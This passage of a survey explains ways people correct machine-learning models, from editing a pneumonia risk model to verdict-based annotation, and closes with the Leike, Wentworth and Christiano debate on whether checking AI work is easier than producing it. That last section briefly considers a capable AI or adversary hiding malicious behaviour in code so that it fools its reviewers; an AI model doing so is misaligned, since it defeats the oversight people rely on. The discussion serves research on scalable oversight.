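where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at and redraw. For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, it is just a pair of numbers.

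In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk from pneumonia. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had treated patients with asthma earlier and more intensively, so their recorded outcomes were better. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have withheld from patients with asthma the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive.

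In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a team that included a physician repaired this model by removing the effect of asthma from the prediction. They used an editing tool that Wang, Kale and colleagues designed for doctors and data scientists and described in *GAM Changer* (2021). A doctor can also use the tool to smooth an implausible jump in the risk curve between the ages of 81 and 87. The tool immediately shows how an edit changes the model's performance and which patients it affects. It also keeps a history, so users can record their reasons and undo changes.

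An edit like this takes minutes and leaves the other curves alone, but its benefit is hard to measure. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, so the repaired model should fit those records slightly worse than the faulty one. The edit is based on medical knowledge that is not in the data, so the correct new value cannot be learned from the data either. Setting asthma's contribution to zero removes a dangerous error, but the model still treats asthma as harmless. Other features that tend to accompany asthma, such as an inhaler prescription, may have some of the same misleading effect. This kind of edit is also not possible in a network that reads X-rays pixel by pixel, because it has no separate curve for asthma.

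### Correcting the reasons for an answer

With less readable models, a person can object to the reason for a particular answer and let the learner adjust the model. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues named this approach explanatory debugging in 2010. The program explains a decision, and the user can correct the explanation as well as the decision. For example, if an email program files a message under "sport" because it contains the word "Monday", the user can tell it to ignore that word.

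CAIPI, a method introduced in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), turns such objections into training data. The learner selects an input and presents its answer with an explanation. If the answer is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts of the input that should not have mattered. The program then makes several copies of the input, changing those parts but keeping the label. For instance, a newsgroup classifier that relies on email headers would receive copies of an atheist's post with different headers. These copies are counterexamples to the shortcut, and any type of classifier can learn from them. When the answer is wrong, however, the user corrects only the label, so the method makes no use of the faulty reason behind the answer. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*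 (2020), which develops the method further, has the same limitation.

Adding altered copies of images to the training data can introduce a new shortcut. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, studied a network that found 86.6% of tennis rackets when a person was in the picture and 41.2% when nobody was. To make the network rely less on people, one could add copies of the racket pictures with the people covered by grey boxes. Every picture with a grey box would then contain a racket, so the network could learn that grey boxes indicate rackets.

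Their method, SPIRE, avoids this by both removing objects from pictures and adding them. Suppose that 90 training pictures show a racket and a person, 10 only a racket, 10 only a person, and 90 neither. SPIRE makes 80 new pictures for each of the two small groups, half by removing an object and half by pasting one in. All four groups then contain 90 pictures, so a person no longer predicts a racket. Grey boxes are also equally common with and without rackets.

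The benefit varied widely. One network used aeroplanes to tell runways from streets. The researchers scored it by average precision, which is high when a model ranks true cases above false ones. On pictures weighted so that aeroplanes gave no advantage, SPIRE raised the score from 48.9 to 83.2, while the score on ordinary pictures fell from 95.0 to 92.8. This worked even though the grey boxes in that task were still correlated with one of the two labels, so such boxes can create a new shortcut but don't always. When the researchers repaired many shortcuts at once in a large photo collection, the balanced score rose only from 46.2 to 47.3, and the ordinary score fell from 64.1 to 63.7. A competing method lowered both scores. The person diagnosing the fault only has to judge whether a pattern is legitimate. But SPIRE's standard version needs the outline of every relevant object, and SPIRE can't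 remove a shortcut that nobody can cut out or paste in.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the training pictures as they are and penalise the learner for using forbidden parts of them. During training, the learner minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here n counts the training examples, k the possible answers, and i the parts of the input, such as pixels. The first term rewards right answers by shrinking as the model gives the correct answer more probability. yₙₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives answer k. The last term, a standard one, keeps the model's internal numbers, θⱼ, small.

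The middle term contains the human feedback. A person sets Aₙᵢ to 1 if pixel i should not matter in image n, and to 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the sum of the model's log probabilities over all answers responds to a tiny change in that pixel. Squaring it penalizes a response in either direction. Training can reduce this penalty only by making the model's output less sensitive to the marked pixels. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the second and third terms relative to the first.

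Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits. They added a grey patch to a corner of each image. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Accuracy on the test images was only 55%, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested without patches. When the researchers marked the patches as forbidden, accuracy rose to 96%. People do not have to mark every example. In a simpler artificial task, marking about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, was enough. If every training batch included some marked examples, 50 were enough.

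λ₁ is hard to choose. Developers normally try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data, but if that data contains the same shortcut, this method favours a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. If λ₁ is far too high, training puts too little weight on getting the answers right, and the model does no better than guessing.

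The penalty also works only when the shortcut occupies a specific part of the image. If the shortcut is a blur or a colour cast over the whole image, marking the affected pixels would also penalize the model for using the object. And because the derivative measures only the effect of tiny changes, a model could pass this check and still change its answer when the whole patch is removed.

### Verdicts and descriptions in place of pixel maps

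Marking pixels in thousands of images is slow. *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024) presents CRAYON, a system that produces an attribution heat map for each training image. People instead decide only whether the highlighted region is relevant. Across three datasets, 5,893 online workers took part.

Waterbirds is a common dataset for testing shortcut repairs. Its training images include 3,498 land birds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 land birds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network can do well by using the background. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations the model handles worst. For the unrepaired network, it was 28.4%.

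Two workers judged whether the highlight in each image was mainly on the bird, and the researchers used only the verdicts on which both workers agreed. They then retrained the network with an extra penalty for each image. M is the old map's value at a pixel and M′ is the new map's, both between 0 and 1. After a "yes", the penalty is the sum of M′ × (1 − M) over all pixels, which penalizes attention to places the network had previously ignored. After a "no", it is the sum of M′ × M, which penalizes attention to the same places as before.

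Worst-group accuracy rose to 72.3%, and verdicts on about 500 of the 4,795 images were enough to reach nearly 70%. The "yes" verdicts alone raised it to 67.4%, while the "no" verdicts alone raised it to 46.6%, because a "no" rules out one region without identifying which other region should count.

The researchers applied other repairs to the same starting models. The table includes a second dataset, in which most smiling people in the training photographs have black hair and most unsmiling people are blond.

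| Repair | Feedback | Worst group, birds | Worst group, smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| Longer training | None | 22.5% | 37.8% |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | Maps of irrelevant pixels | 54.0% | 42.2% |
| GradMask | Maps of relevant pixels | 58.4% | 8.4% |
| Bounding boxes | Boxes around relevant parts | 66.4% | 33.3% |
| CRAYON | Yes-or-no verdicts | 72.3% | 83.3% |

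GradMask, which penalises attention outside the relevant pixels, doubled the worst-group accuracy for birds but made the smile detector far worse. The researchers suspect that its masking altered the faces so much that the network no longer recognised them as faces. The bounding boxes around the eyes and mouth also included parts of the nose and cheeks, where hair often falls. The datasets or the researchers supplied the maps and boxes for these comparisons, so the table does not measure how well ordinary workers would have drawn them.

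CRAYON is simple only because someone has already diagnosed the problem. The workers did not have to discover that the background was at fault, because they were asked to look for the bird. The method also has the weaknesses of heat maps, and it does not help when the shortcut is on the bird itself.

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) has people find the fault and describe it in words. Its program shows the user images from one class in two groups, those the model got right and those it got wrong. The user completes a sentence about what the wrong ones contain, for example "forest". CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, then sorts the images into those that fit the description and those that don't. The user can check how well this separates errors from correct answers and try other words. To repair the model, the program splits that class's training images in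 the same way and retrains the model's last layer to reduce its average error on whichever part it handles worse.

Twenty-six people without expertise in the task spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets. With each person's best description, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds averaged 69.8%, compared with 63.4% after ordinary training. (The starting model was stronger than CRAYON's, so the two methods' results are not comparable.) For a model that recognised blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.1% to 83.7%. Giving the two classes equal weight had already raised it to 65.8% without human feedback, so people's descriptions account for only part of the gain. The averages also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers picked each person's best description by the accuracy it led to, which a user would not know in advance.

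On Waterbirds, the repair lowered average accuracy from 96.0% to 84.1%. One of the researchers' own descriptions produced a similar drop. The repaired model would be the worse choice for an application in which birds nearly always appear in their usual surroundings.

The researchers also used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and found 31 groups of images that a standard model handled badly. For instance, the model recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. The repair raised average accuracy on these difficult groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The model still misclassified most of the difficult images. Clarify cannot help with faults that are hard to describe in a few words, or with images that CLIP handles poorly, such as medical scans. Some participants noticed only large, conspicuous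 objects, and others wrote descriptions too general to be useful.

### Removing and adding internal features

A person can also judge the features inside a network. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried this on a small language model, Pythia-70M, which they had trained to classify professions using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender matched profession perfectly in these biographies, so a classifier of gender would fit the training data as well as a classifier of profession. In a balanced test that included female professors and male nurses, the model's accuracy on the group it classified worst was 24.4%.

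Their method, SHIFT, works on the components that sparse autoencoders find in the network's activity. The researchers estimated how much each component contributed to the classifier's answers and selected the 67 that contributed most. They looked at the passages that activated each one and judged 55 of them irrelevant to a person's profession, such as one that promoted female-associated words. After they set those 55 to zero, worst-group accuracy rose to 76.0%, and the classifier's answers no longer matched gender much more often than chance.

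Removing components can also damage the intended skill, so the researchers then retrained the classifier on the same biographies. Although gender still predicted every label, the shortcut did not return, and worst-group accuracy reached 89.0%. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 91.9%. The repair came close to that without any new labels, but the people who judged the components had created the shortcut themselves and knew what to expect. When the researchers removed 55 individual neurons instead, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%, even though they had used the balanced data to choose them. Most single neurons had no meaning that a person could recognise.

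SHIFT depends on the autoencoders, which take a lot of computation to train for a large model and leave part of the network's activity unexplained. It also needs the components it removes to be irrelevant to everything the model has to do. This was a problem for CRAYON when it removed neurons that workers had judged irrelevant. Removing them helped in tasks involving birds and smiles, but hardly at all in a task with nine classes, because a feature that is irrelevant to one class can matter for another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a recent review, again illustrates SHIFT with a model that has to tell doctors from nurses. A general chatbot would be a harder case because it needs to represent gender to get pronouns right. Deleting its gender components could stop it from stereotyping nurses but also damage its grammar.

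Sometimes a model fails because it lacks a feature. Suppose a household robot carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and its owner pushes the arm aside. The robot chooses its movements by a weighted sum of features that its designers programmed, and distance from a laptop is not one of them. More pushes cannot fix this misspecification.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, gave a robot a way to detect this situation. The robot estimates how well its known features explain the push. If they explain it poorly, it asks for "feature traces". The owner places the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and guides it away until the distance feels safe, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The robot trains a small neural network, φ, to assign each position a value that falls along every trace. For any two positions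 s and s′, it models the probability that the feature is stronger at s as

P = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

A single trace with 20 recorded positions yields 190 pairwise comparisons, so a few traces provide a lot of data. The robot then adds the new feature to its list and uses the original push to work out how much weight to give it.

Bobu and colleagues found that the robot needed less human input than one that learned from demonstrations of the whole task, and that what it learned carried over better to new situations. They tested this with a real robot arm and in a user study in simulation. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), an extended version of the work, participants could teach good features and found the procedure intuitive. Teaching takes more effort when several features are missing, since each one needs its own traces. In *Unified Learning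 from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), the teacher gave ten traces for each missing feature, and a newer method that combines several kinds of feedback did better than Bobu's.

The owner has to know what the push was meant to correct and be able to show it by moving the arm. Distance from an object is easy to show, but slowing down near objects is harder. Guiding the arm is not enough if the feature depends on something else that moves. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends the method to traces in which people move objects. A new feature can also contain a shortcut. When Bobu and colleagues gave the network both the positions and orientations of the robot's parts, it picked up accidental correlations between them, so they had to train each feature on only one of the two.

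## What a verdict tells a learner compared with a label

CRAYON's models improved less from "no" verdicts than from "yes" verdicts, and any learner that trains on verdicts has the same problem. A verdict gives the learner the right answer only if the proposal was correct, whereas a label always does. But people give verdicts much faster than labels, so a learner may still learn more from an hour of verdicts than from an hour of labels.

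### Counting bits

Information theory measures an answer by how much uncertainty it removes. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If an image is equally likely to belong to any of k classes, its label carries log₂ k bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the class by halving the possibilities each time. With 1,000 classes, the label carries 9.97 bits.

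Now suppose that a model proposes a class and is right with probability p. On average, the verdict carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is one bit, when the model is right half of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, a verdict carries only 0.47 bits, because the answer is usually the expected "yes".

When a learner proposes one of 1,000 classes and is told only whether the proposal is right, a "yes" gives it the label, but a "no" leaves 999 classes. Finding the right one then takes another 9.96 bits if they are all equally likely. A "no" gives more information when the proposal was more likely to be right. It gives 3.3 bits if the proposal had a 90% chance of being right, but only 0.0014 bits if it was a blind guess.

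A fair comparison should also count only the part of a label that the learner could not already predict. A label shows whether the proposal was right and, if not, which class is correct. It carries H(p) + (1 − p) log₂(k − 1) bits, again assuming that the other classes are equally likely. With 1,000 classes and a model that is right 90% of the time, a label carries 1.47 bits, about three times as much as a verdict but far less than 9.97 bits.

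### Information per minute

In *One-bit Supervision for Image Classification*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2020) asked three people to judge proposed classes for 100 photographs from a 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Half of the proposals were right. A verdict took 2.72 seconds on average, and 92.3% were correct. A full label takes about a minute, according to an earlier study the paper cites, partly because it is hard to remember all the categories. The table combines these times with the formulas above and assumes that people make no mistakes.

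| How often the model is right | Bits per verdict | Bits from a minute of verdicts | Bits from one label (a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 1.8 | 9.95 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 22.1 | 5.98 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 10.3 | 1.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

At these speeds, verdicts give more information per minute than labels once the model is right about 9% of the time. Mistaken verdicts reduce the advantage. If people misjudge 7.7% of both right and wrong proposals, a minute of verdicts on a model that is right half the time yields about 13 bits instead of 22. The comparison is rough because the times for verdicts and labels come from different people and studies.

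More bits also don't guarantee a better model. Hu and colleagues trained two learners on CIFAR100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. One received 10,000 labels. The other received 3,000 labels and 47,000 verdicts, which the researchers generated from the known answers instead of asking people. They counted each verdict as one bit, which made the two budgets about equal. The verdicts confirmed 25,300 proposals, so the second learner had 28,300 right answers, nearly three times as many as the first. It still did worse than the first when it trained without the "no" verdicts. The confirmed images were mostly easy ones that it could already classify. Using each "no" to push the probability of the rejected class to zero raised its accuracy by 4.37 percentage points, which put it 4.00 points ahead of the first.

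A better question can make a "no" more useful. In *Active Learning with Partial Feedback* (Hu, 2018), the learner can ask about a group of classes, such as whether a picture shows any kind of dog, so a "no" eliminates many classes at once. This reduced the cost of labelling all of the TinyImageNet image collection by 42%. *Optimal and Efficient Binary Questioning for Human-in-the-Loop Annotation* (2023) groups items instead of classes, so one "yes" can label three items. If each proposed label is right 90% of the time, a group of six or seven is entirely right about half of the time, and the answer for the whole group gives nearly a full bit of information. The reviewer still has to look at every item, though, so grouping mainly saves clicks.

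Another solution is to ask for the label whenever the answer is "no". *Active Label Correction for Semantic Segmentation with Foundation Models* (2024) estimates that this saves a fraction (1 − 1/log₂ k) × p of the effort of labelling everything, if effort is proportional to the number of bits in the answer. For 1,000 classes and a model that is right 90% of the time, the saving is 81%. The saving is similar with ImageNet times, where checking an image takes 2.72 seconds and labelling it takes a minute. If one image in ten needs a label, the average is 8.7 seconds per image instead of 60.

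### Asking about an item or about the whole rule

A person can also judge a complete rule. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies how many questions a learner needs when it can choose what to ask. In a membership query, the learner asks whether an item belongs to the category it is learning, and the answer is a label. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule, and the person either accepts it or gives a counterexample.

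Suppose exactly one of 1,000 items is faulty. If the learner asks for labels, it may need 999 questions, because each "not faulty" rules out only one item. Proposing "only item 7 is faulty" may be no better. If item 7 is fine, the person can give it as the counterexample, and the learner may still make 998 more wrong guesses. But if the learner proposes "none is faulty", the only possible counterexample is the faulty item, so one question is enough. The learner knows this rule is wrong and proposes it only to get the counterexample.

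This is consistent with the one-bit limit because the person's reply also picks out one item among 1,000, which carries 9.97 bits. The person may have to inspect 999 items to find that one, so the total work may be the same even though the number of questions has fallen from 999 to one. Equivalence queries save work when someone learns of a failure without searching for it, for instance when a customer returns the faulty item.

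Angluin describes a general version of this trick. The learner keeps a list of all the rules that fit the answers so far and proposes a rule that labels each item the way most of them do. A counterexample is an item the majority got wrong, so it eliminates at least half of the list, and 1,000 candidate rules require at most ten questions. In the faulty-item example, 999 of the 1,000 candidates classify any given item as fine, so the majority rule is "none is faulty".

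The majority rule may fall outside the class of rules the learner can normally use. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, give the example of learning a ranking, where a majority vote among several rankings can place A above B, B above C and C above A, which is not a ranking. They therefore study learners that propose only rules from their own class but receive counterexamples chosen less adversarially. If the person picks a counterexample at random, even the proposal "only item 7 is faulty" works well. When exactly one other item is faulty, the proposal is wrong about both that item and item 7, so each answer has a 50% chance of revealing the fault.

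Users of chatbots often report that an answer is wrong without giving the right one. This makes no difference when there are two possible labels, but with k labels it can multiply the number of rounds by a factor that grows like k log k.

Nobody can inspect a large neural network and confirm that its whole rule is right. Angluin suggests testing the rule on random labelled items as a practical substitute for an equivalence query. A rule that fails on a share ε of items passes q such tests with probability (1 − ε)^q, so a rule that is wrong 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 tests. Rarer faults are much harder to find this way. The rule "None is faulty", which is wrong about one item in 1,000, would pass a check of 299 different items 70% of the time.

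Membership queries can also be impractical because the learner may be unable to produce a realistic example to query, such as an X-ray with a particular combination of features.

### When no available rule is right

These results assume that one of the learner's candidate rules is correct. Suppose two of the 1,000 items are faulty, but the learner only considers rules with one faulty item. If it asks for labels, it stops at the first fault and never learns of the second. If it uses equivalence queries, the person might reject "none is faulty" by pointing to item 412, and would then reject "only item 412 is faulty" by pointing to the other fault, item 77. No candidate fits both answers, so the learner can tell that its class of rules is misspecified. But it still can't express the right rule, so the person will have to reject everything it proposes.

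The learner can then only look for the least bad rule. Theorists call this agnostic learning, which *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning* (2023) defines as finding the best approximation within a class without assumptions about the data. A single counterexample is no longer a reason to discard a rule, since a rule that fails on 1% of items and a rule that fails on 20% both have counterexamples. To compare them, the learner needs labels for randomly chosen items. In a random sample of 100, the first rule would make about one error and the second about 20.

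A learner needs similar caution when people make mistakes, which Angluin expects in any practical setting. If it discards every rule that conflicts with an answer, one wrong answer can eliminate the right rule.

### Correcting a small part

In *Learning from partial correction*, Dasgupta and Luby (2017) propose a compromise between labelling single items and judging a whole rule. Their example is a biologist who helps a program build a family tree of many species. The complete tree is too large to check, so in each round the program picks six species at random and shows how the current tree connects them. The biologist either accepts this small tree or corrects one group of three, for example by saying that dolphins and whales belong together, apart from zebras.

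Six species contain 20 groups of three, so the biologist can confirm 20 relationships with one click. A rejection comes with one correct relationship, so it is more useful than a bare "no". The biologist also has to look for errors among only six species.

How fast the program learns depends on which error the expert corrects. Suppose a program is learning the pass mark of an exam. The true pass mark is 40, but the program has so far set it at 80, so it wrongly fails students who scored 45, 60 and 78. Correcting the 45 would lower the program's pass mark to 45. An expert might naturally correct the 78 instead, because it is the most glaring mistake, but that would lower the pass mark only to 78. In a similar example, Dasgupta and Luby prove that if each display has c parts, the expert's choices can speed up learning by a factor of up to c, or slow it down by a factor of the same order.

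They also prove a limit on how slow learning can be, whichever errors the expert chooses to correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program finds a rule that makes a mistake in at most a share ε of displays within

2c × (2 ln(|H|/δ)/ε + 1)

rounds, where |H| is the number of candidate rules. For 1,000 candidates, 20 parts, an error of 10% and a confidence of 95%, this is just under 8,000 rounds. As a worst-case guarantee, it may be far more than a program needs in practice. It also requires one of the candidates to be right and the expert to make no mistakes. If the biologist accepts a display and overlooks an error, the program treats all 20 relationships as confirmed and may discard the true tree.

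### Approving boxes instead of drawing them

To train a program to find objects in photographs, researchers usually have people draw a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object. *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2016) tested whether verdicts could replace this drawing. The study used 3,550 photographs labelled with the kinds of object in them, such as "cat", but not with the objects' positions. An automatic method produced a first detector, which proposed one box per kind of object in each photograph. Five people answered "yes" or "no" to each box. The detector then trained on the accepted boxes and proposed new ones for the remaining photographs.

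A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. After a "no", the program removed the rejected box from its candidates, along with every other box that overlapped it by that much. This could remove a box that was good enough, but not the true box, because a box that overlapped the true box by that much would have been correct.

The researchers first simulated perfect verdicts to see how much the rejections helped. When the program learned only from the accepted boxes, the share of objects it located correctly rose from 43% to 82%, after an average of four checks per photograph. When it also used rejections to narrow the search, it reached 82% after two checks or fewer, and eventually 95%.

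They also tried a version in which people named the type of error. For example, if the box covered only part of a cat, the program could remove every candidate that did not contain the box. If the box held the whole cat and some background, the program could remove every candidate outside it. In the simulation, this version located 96% of the objects after 2.5 checks per photograph.

The table shows the results with real people. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average precision score used for SPIRE, averaged over the 20 kinds of object. The drawing times, with and without quality control, come from an earlier project.

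| Human input | Time per answer | Total time | Objects located | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the image labels | – | – | 43% | 27% |
| "Yes" or "no" | 1.6 s | 5.8 h | 83% | 45% |
| "Yes" or the type of error | 2.4 s | 7.7 h | 81% | 45% |
| Drawn boxes | 26–42 s | 33–53 h | – | 51% |
| Drawn boxes, limited time | 26–42 s | 5.8 h | – | 30–33% |

Training on verdicts produced a detector nearly as good as the one trained on drawn boxes, in a sixth to a ninth of the time. Given equal time, verdicts produced a much better detector than drawing did. The gap between verdicts and full drawing remained with a larger network and all 5,011 photographs, where verdicts scored 58% and drawn boxes scored 66%.

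Naming the error made each answer take 50% longer, so it could save time only by cutting the number of answers by more than a third. The times imply about 13,000 plain verdicts and 11,550 detailed ones, a reduction of only 11%. A choice among five answers can carry up to 2.3 bits, but the extra information helped little because the plain method usually found the object quickly.

About 15% of the "yes" verdicts and 9% of the "no" verdicts were wrong, and nearly half of the mistakes involved objects that filled less than a tenth of the picture. The mistakes did little harm to the detector because most involved borderline boxes that still roughly covered the object. Wrong verdicts could do much more harm in a task where a roughly correct answer is useless.

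The time verdicts save also depends on how long it takes to draw a box. *Learning Intelligent Dialogs for Bounding Box Annotation* (Konyushkova, Uijlings and colleagues, 2017) cites a newer drawing method that takes seven seconds per box. At that speed, drawing all the boxes would take about nine hours instead of 33, and would produce a better detector than 5.8 hours of verdicts did.

They derive a rule for choosing between checking a proposed box and drawing one. If a check takes t_V seconds, drawing takes t_D, and the person accepts the proposal with probability p, then checking first takes t_V + (1 − p) × t_D seconds on average. This is faster than drawing straight away if p is greater than t_V/t_D. With checks of 1.6 seconds, the threshold is 6% when drawing takes 26 seconds and 23% when it takes seven. The best strategy is to show the candidate boxes from most to least likely to be accepted,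 and to ask the person to draw once the chance of acceptance falls below the threshold.

As the model improves, more proposals pass this threshold. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that in one task, the share of its annotation tool's proposals that people accepted unchanged rose from 0% to 77% over 20 rounds of retraining, and the time per image fell. But people can accept inaccurate proposals, and seeing a proposal can bias their judgment.

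Studies often report how many marks people made instead of how long they worked. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of tools for outlining objects, warns that fewer marks need not mean less effort. One study in the review gave two people equal time to correct a model's outlines or to label images in full. Measurements from the resulting models matched the reference with an R² of 0.80 for corrections and 0.75 for full labels (1 is a perfect match). The difference was not statistically significant, and two people are too few to show that the methods are equally good.

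### Verdicts on outlines at a larger scale

In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) used verdicts to help train a model that outlines every object matching a phrase, such as "yellow school bus". A program proposes the outlines. A reviewer accepts or rejects each one, then checks whether any matching object is missing. Only images that fail this second check go to a person who corrects the outlines by hand.

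The researchers measured the average time per image-phrase pair in four versions of the process. In 88.5% of the pairs, the image contained nothing that matched the phrase.

| Process | Object present | Object absent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person outlines from scratch | 236 s | 71 s | 90 s |
| Person edits proposed outlines | 205 s | 70 s | 86 s |
| People give verdicts, then correct | 207 s | 30 s | 50 s |
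| AI gives verdicts, people correct | 152 s | 6 s | 23 s |

When the object was present, human verdicts saved no time compared with editing the proposals directly. Almost all of the gain came from images without the object, where the reviewer only had to confirm that nothing was missing. The advantage would therefore be smaller in a collection where most phrases match something in the image. Confirming that nothing was missing is similar to checking the proposal "none is faulty", except that one picture is much quicker to search than 1,000 items.

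The AI reviewers in the fastest version had learned from people's earlier verdicts. In separate tests, they did about as well as human reviewers, so Carion and colleagues infer that all four versions produced outlines of similar quality.

In video, proposals and human verdicts made the work slower. For phrases that matched something, people took 2,307 seconds per phrase when they worked from scratch and 3,221 seconds when they checked and corrected proposals. They also found 9% more objects with the proposals, which drew their attention to places where an object might be.

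## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

The people who checked SAM 3's outlines could also have drawn them. But people also use AI for work they could not do themselves, such as proving a theorem outside their field or writing a program too large for one person to read. They can oversee such work only if they can recognise a good answer that they could not have produced.

### Leike's argument and the meaning of NP

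In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023), who then worked at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. He was responding to the worry that AI takes on harder tasks as it improves, while people do not get better at evaluating them. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could not play in, and a buyer can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. A programmer who is told which input makes which line fail can confirm the bug much faster than they could find it. Leike claims that the principle also holds for academic research, including alignment research, so people could have AI do that research and judge the results.

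He also cites NP, a standard example from computer science. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a piece of evidence, called a witness, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Suppose someone has 50 numbers and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly 10,000. There are 2⁵⁰ possible selections, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 36 years. Someone who is given the right selection can check it by adding up its numbers.

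P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but not to solve, but nobody has proved it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts his confidence at 96% (Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a central NP problem takes exponentially long to solve, and he raised it again when AI systems proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The gap between checking and solving is therefore narrower than many researchers had assumed, but probably real. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would only describe how difficulty grows in the hardest cases, so it would not show that a particular program or research paper is easy to check.

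### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a more basic objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the example supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops instead of running forever. This is trivial, since a program that prints one word halts. Checking whether a program halts is harder, because no method works for every program.

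But the comparison is uneven, because the writer can pick one easy program while the checker has to handle any program. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, illustrates this in the comments with the task of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is easy to make and easy to check. A pile that barely exceeds six inches is hard to check, but the checker can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who receives a program that may or may not halt can ask for one that obviously does.

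The writer can also supply evidence. The newsletter Computer Things notes that if the writer states how many steps a program takes to halt, the checker can run it for that many steps to confirm that it halts, though the number may be too large for this to be practical. Another commenter on Wentworth's post suggests multiplying two large primes. Confirming that the result is a product of two primes is very hard given only the result, but easy given the primes as well. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, study a related contrast between finding true statements about a program and checking statements already supplied.

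A checker who sends back everything unclear will reject some right answers but let fewer wrong ones through. This is worthwhile when a new attempt takes little effort, as is often the case with AI. It doesn't help with a wrong answer that looks clear, and this is where Wentworth and Christiano still disagree. Wentworth expects the worst trouble when an adversary searches for answers that fool the checker. Christiano replies that other people or AI systems can look for the flaw, and that a correct claim about a flaw is usually easy to confirm. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies this idea to mathematical proofs, using one step to propose errors and a separate step to check whether they are real.

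Christiano asked for examples of flaws that remain hard to recognise after someone has pointed them out. He had looked at a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown them. Wentworth answered that people would rarely notice counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano responded that researchers can still look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software a successful attack shows that the flaw is real. This makes the disagreement testable, at least for software. But contest entries are short programs written by people, so they are limited evidence about what a more capable AI could hide in a large program.

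### Checking that nothing is missing

Confirming a reported flaw is different from confirming that there are no others. With the 50 numbers, a selection that adds up to 10,000 proves that such a selection exists, but if there is none, there may be no short proof of that, and the definition of NP does not require one. A claim that a program is secure is like the claim that no selection works, because it covers every possible attack.

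Wentworth argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem. If reviewers faced a death sentence for missing one, he expects almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a bad result.

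Suppose a reviewer catches each flaw in a program with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. If the program has 20 flaws, the reviewer is almost certain to find at least one, and so is very good at deciding whether to reject the whole program. But the reviewer has only a 12% chance of finding all 20. If the author fixes the reported flaws and then releases the program, about two flaws remain on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a single flaw can do.

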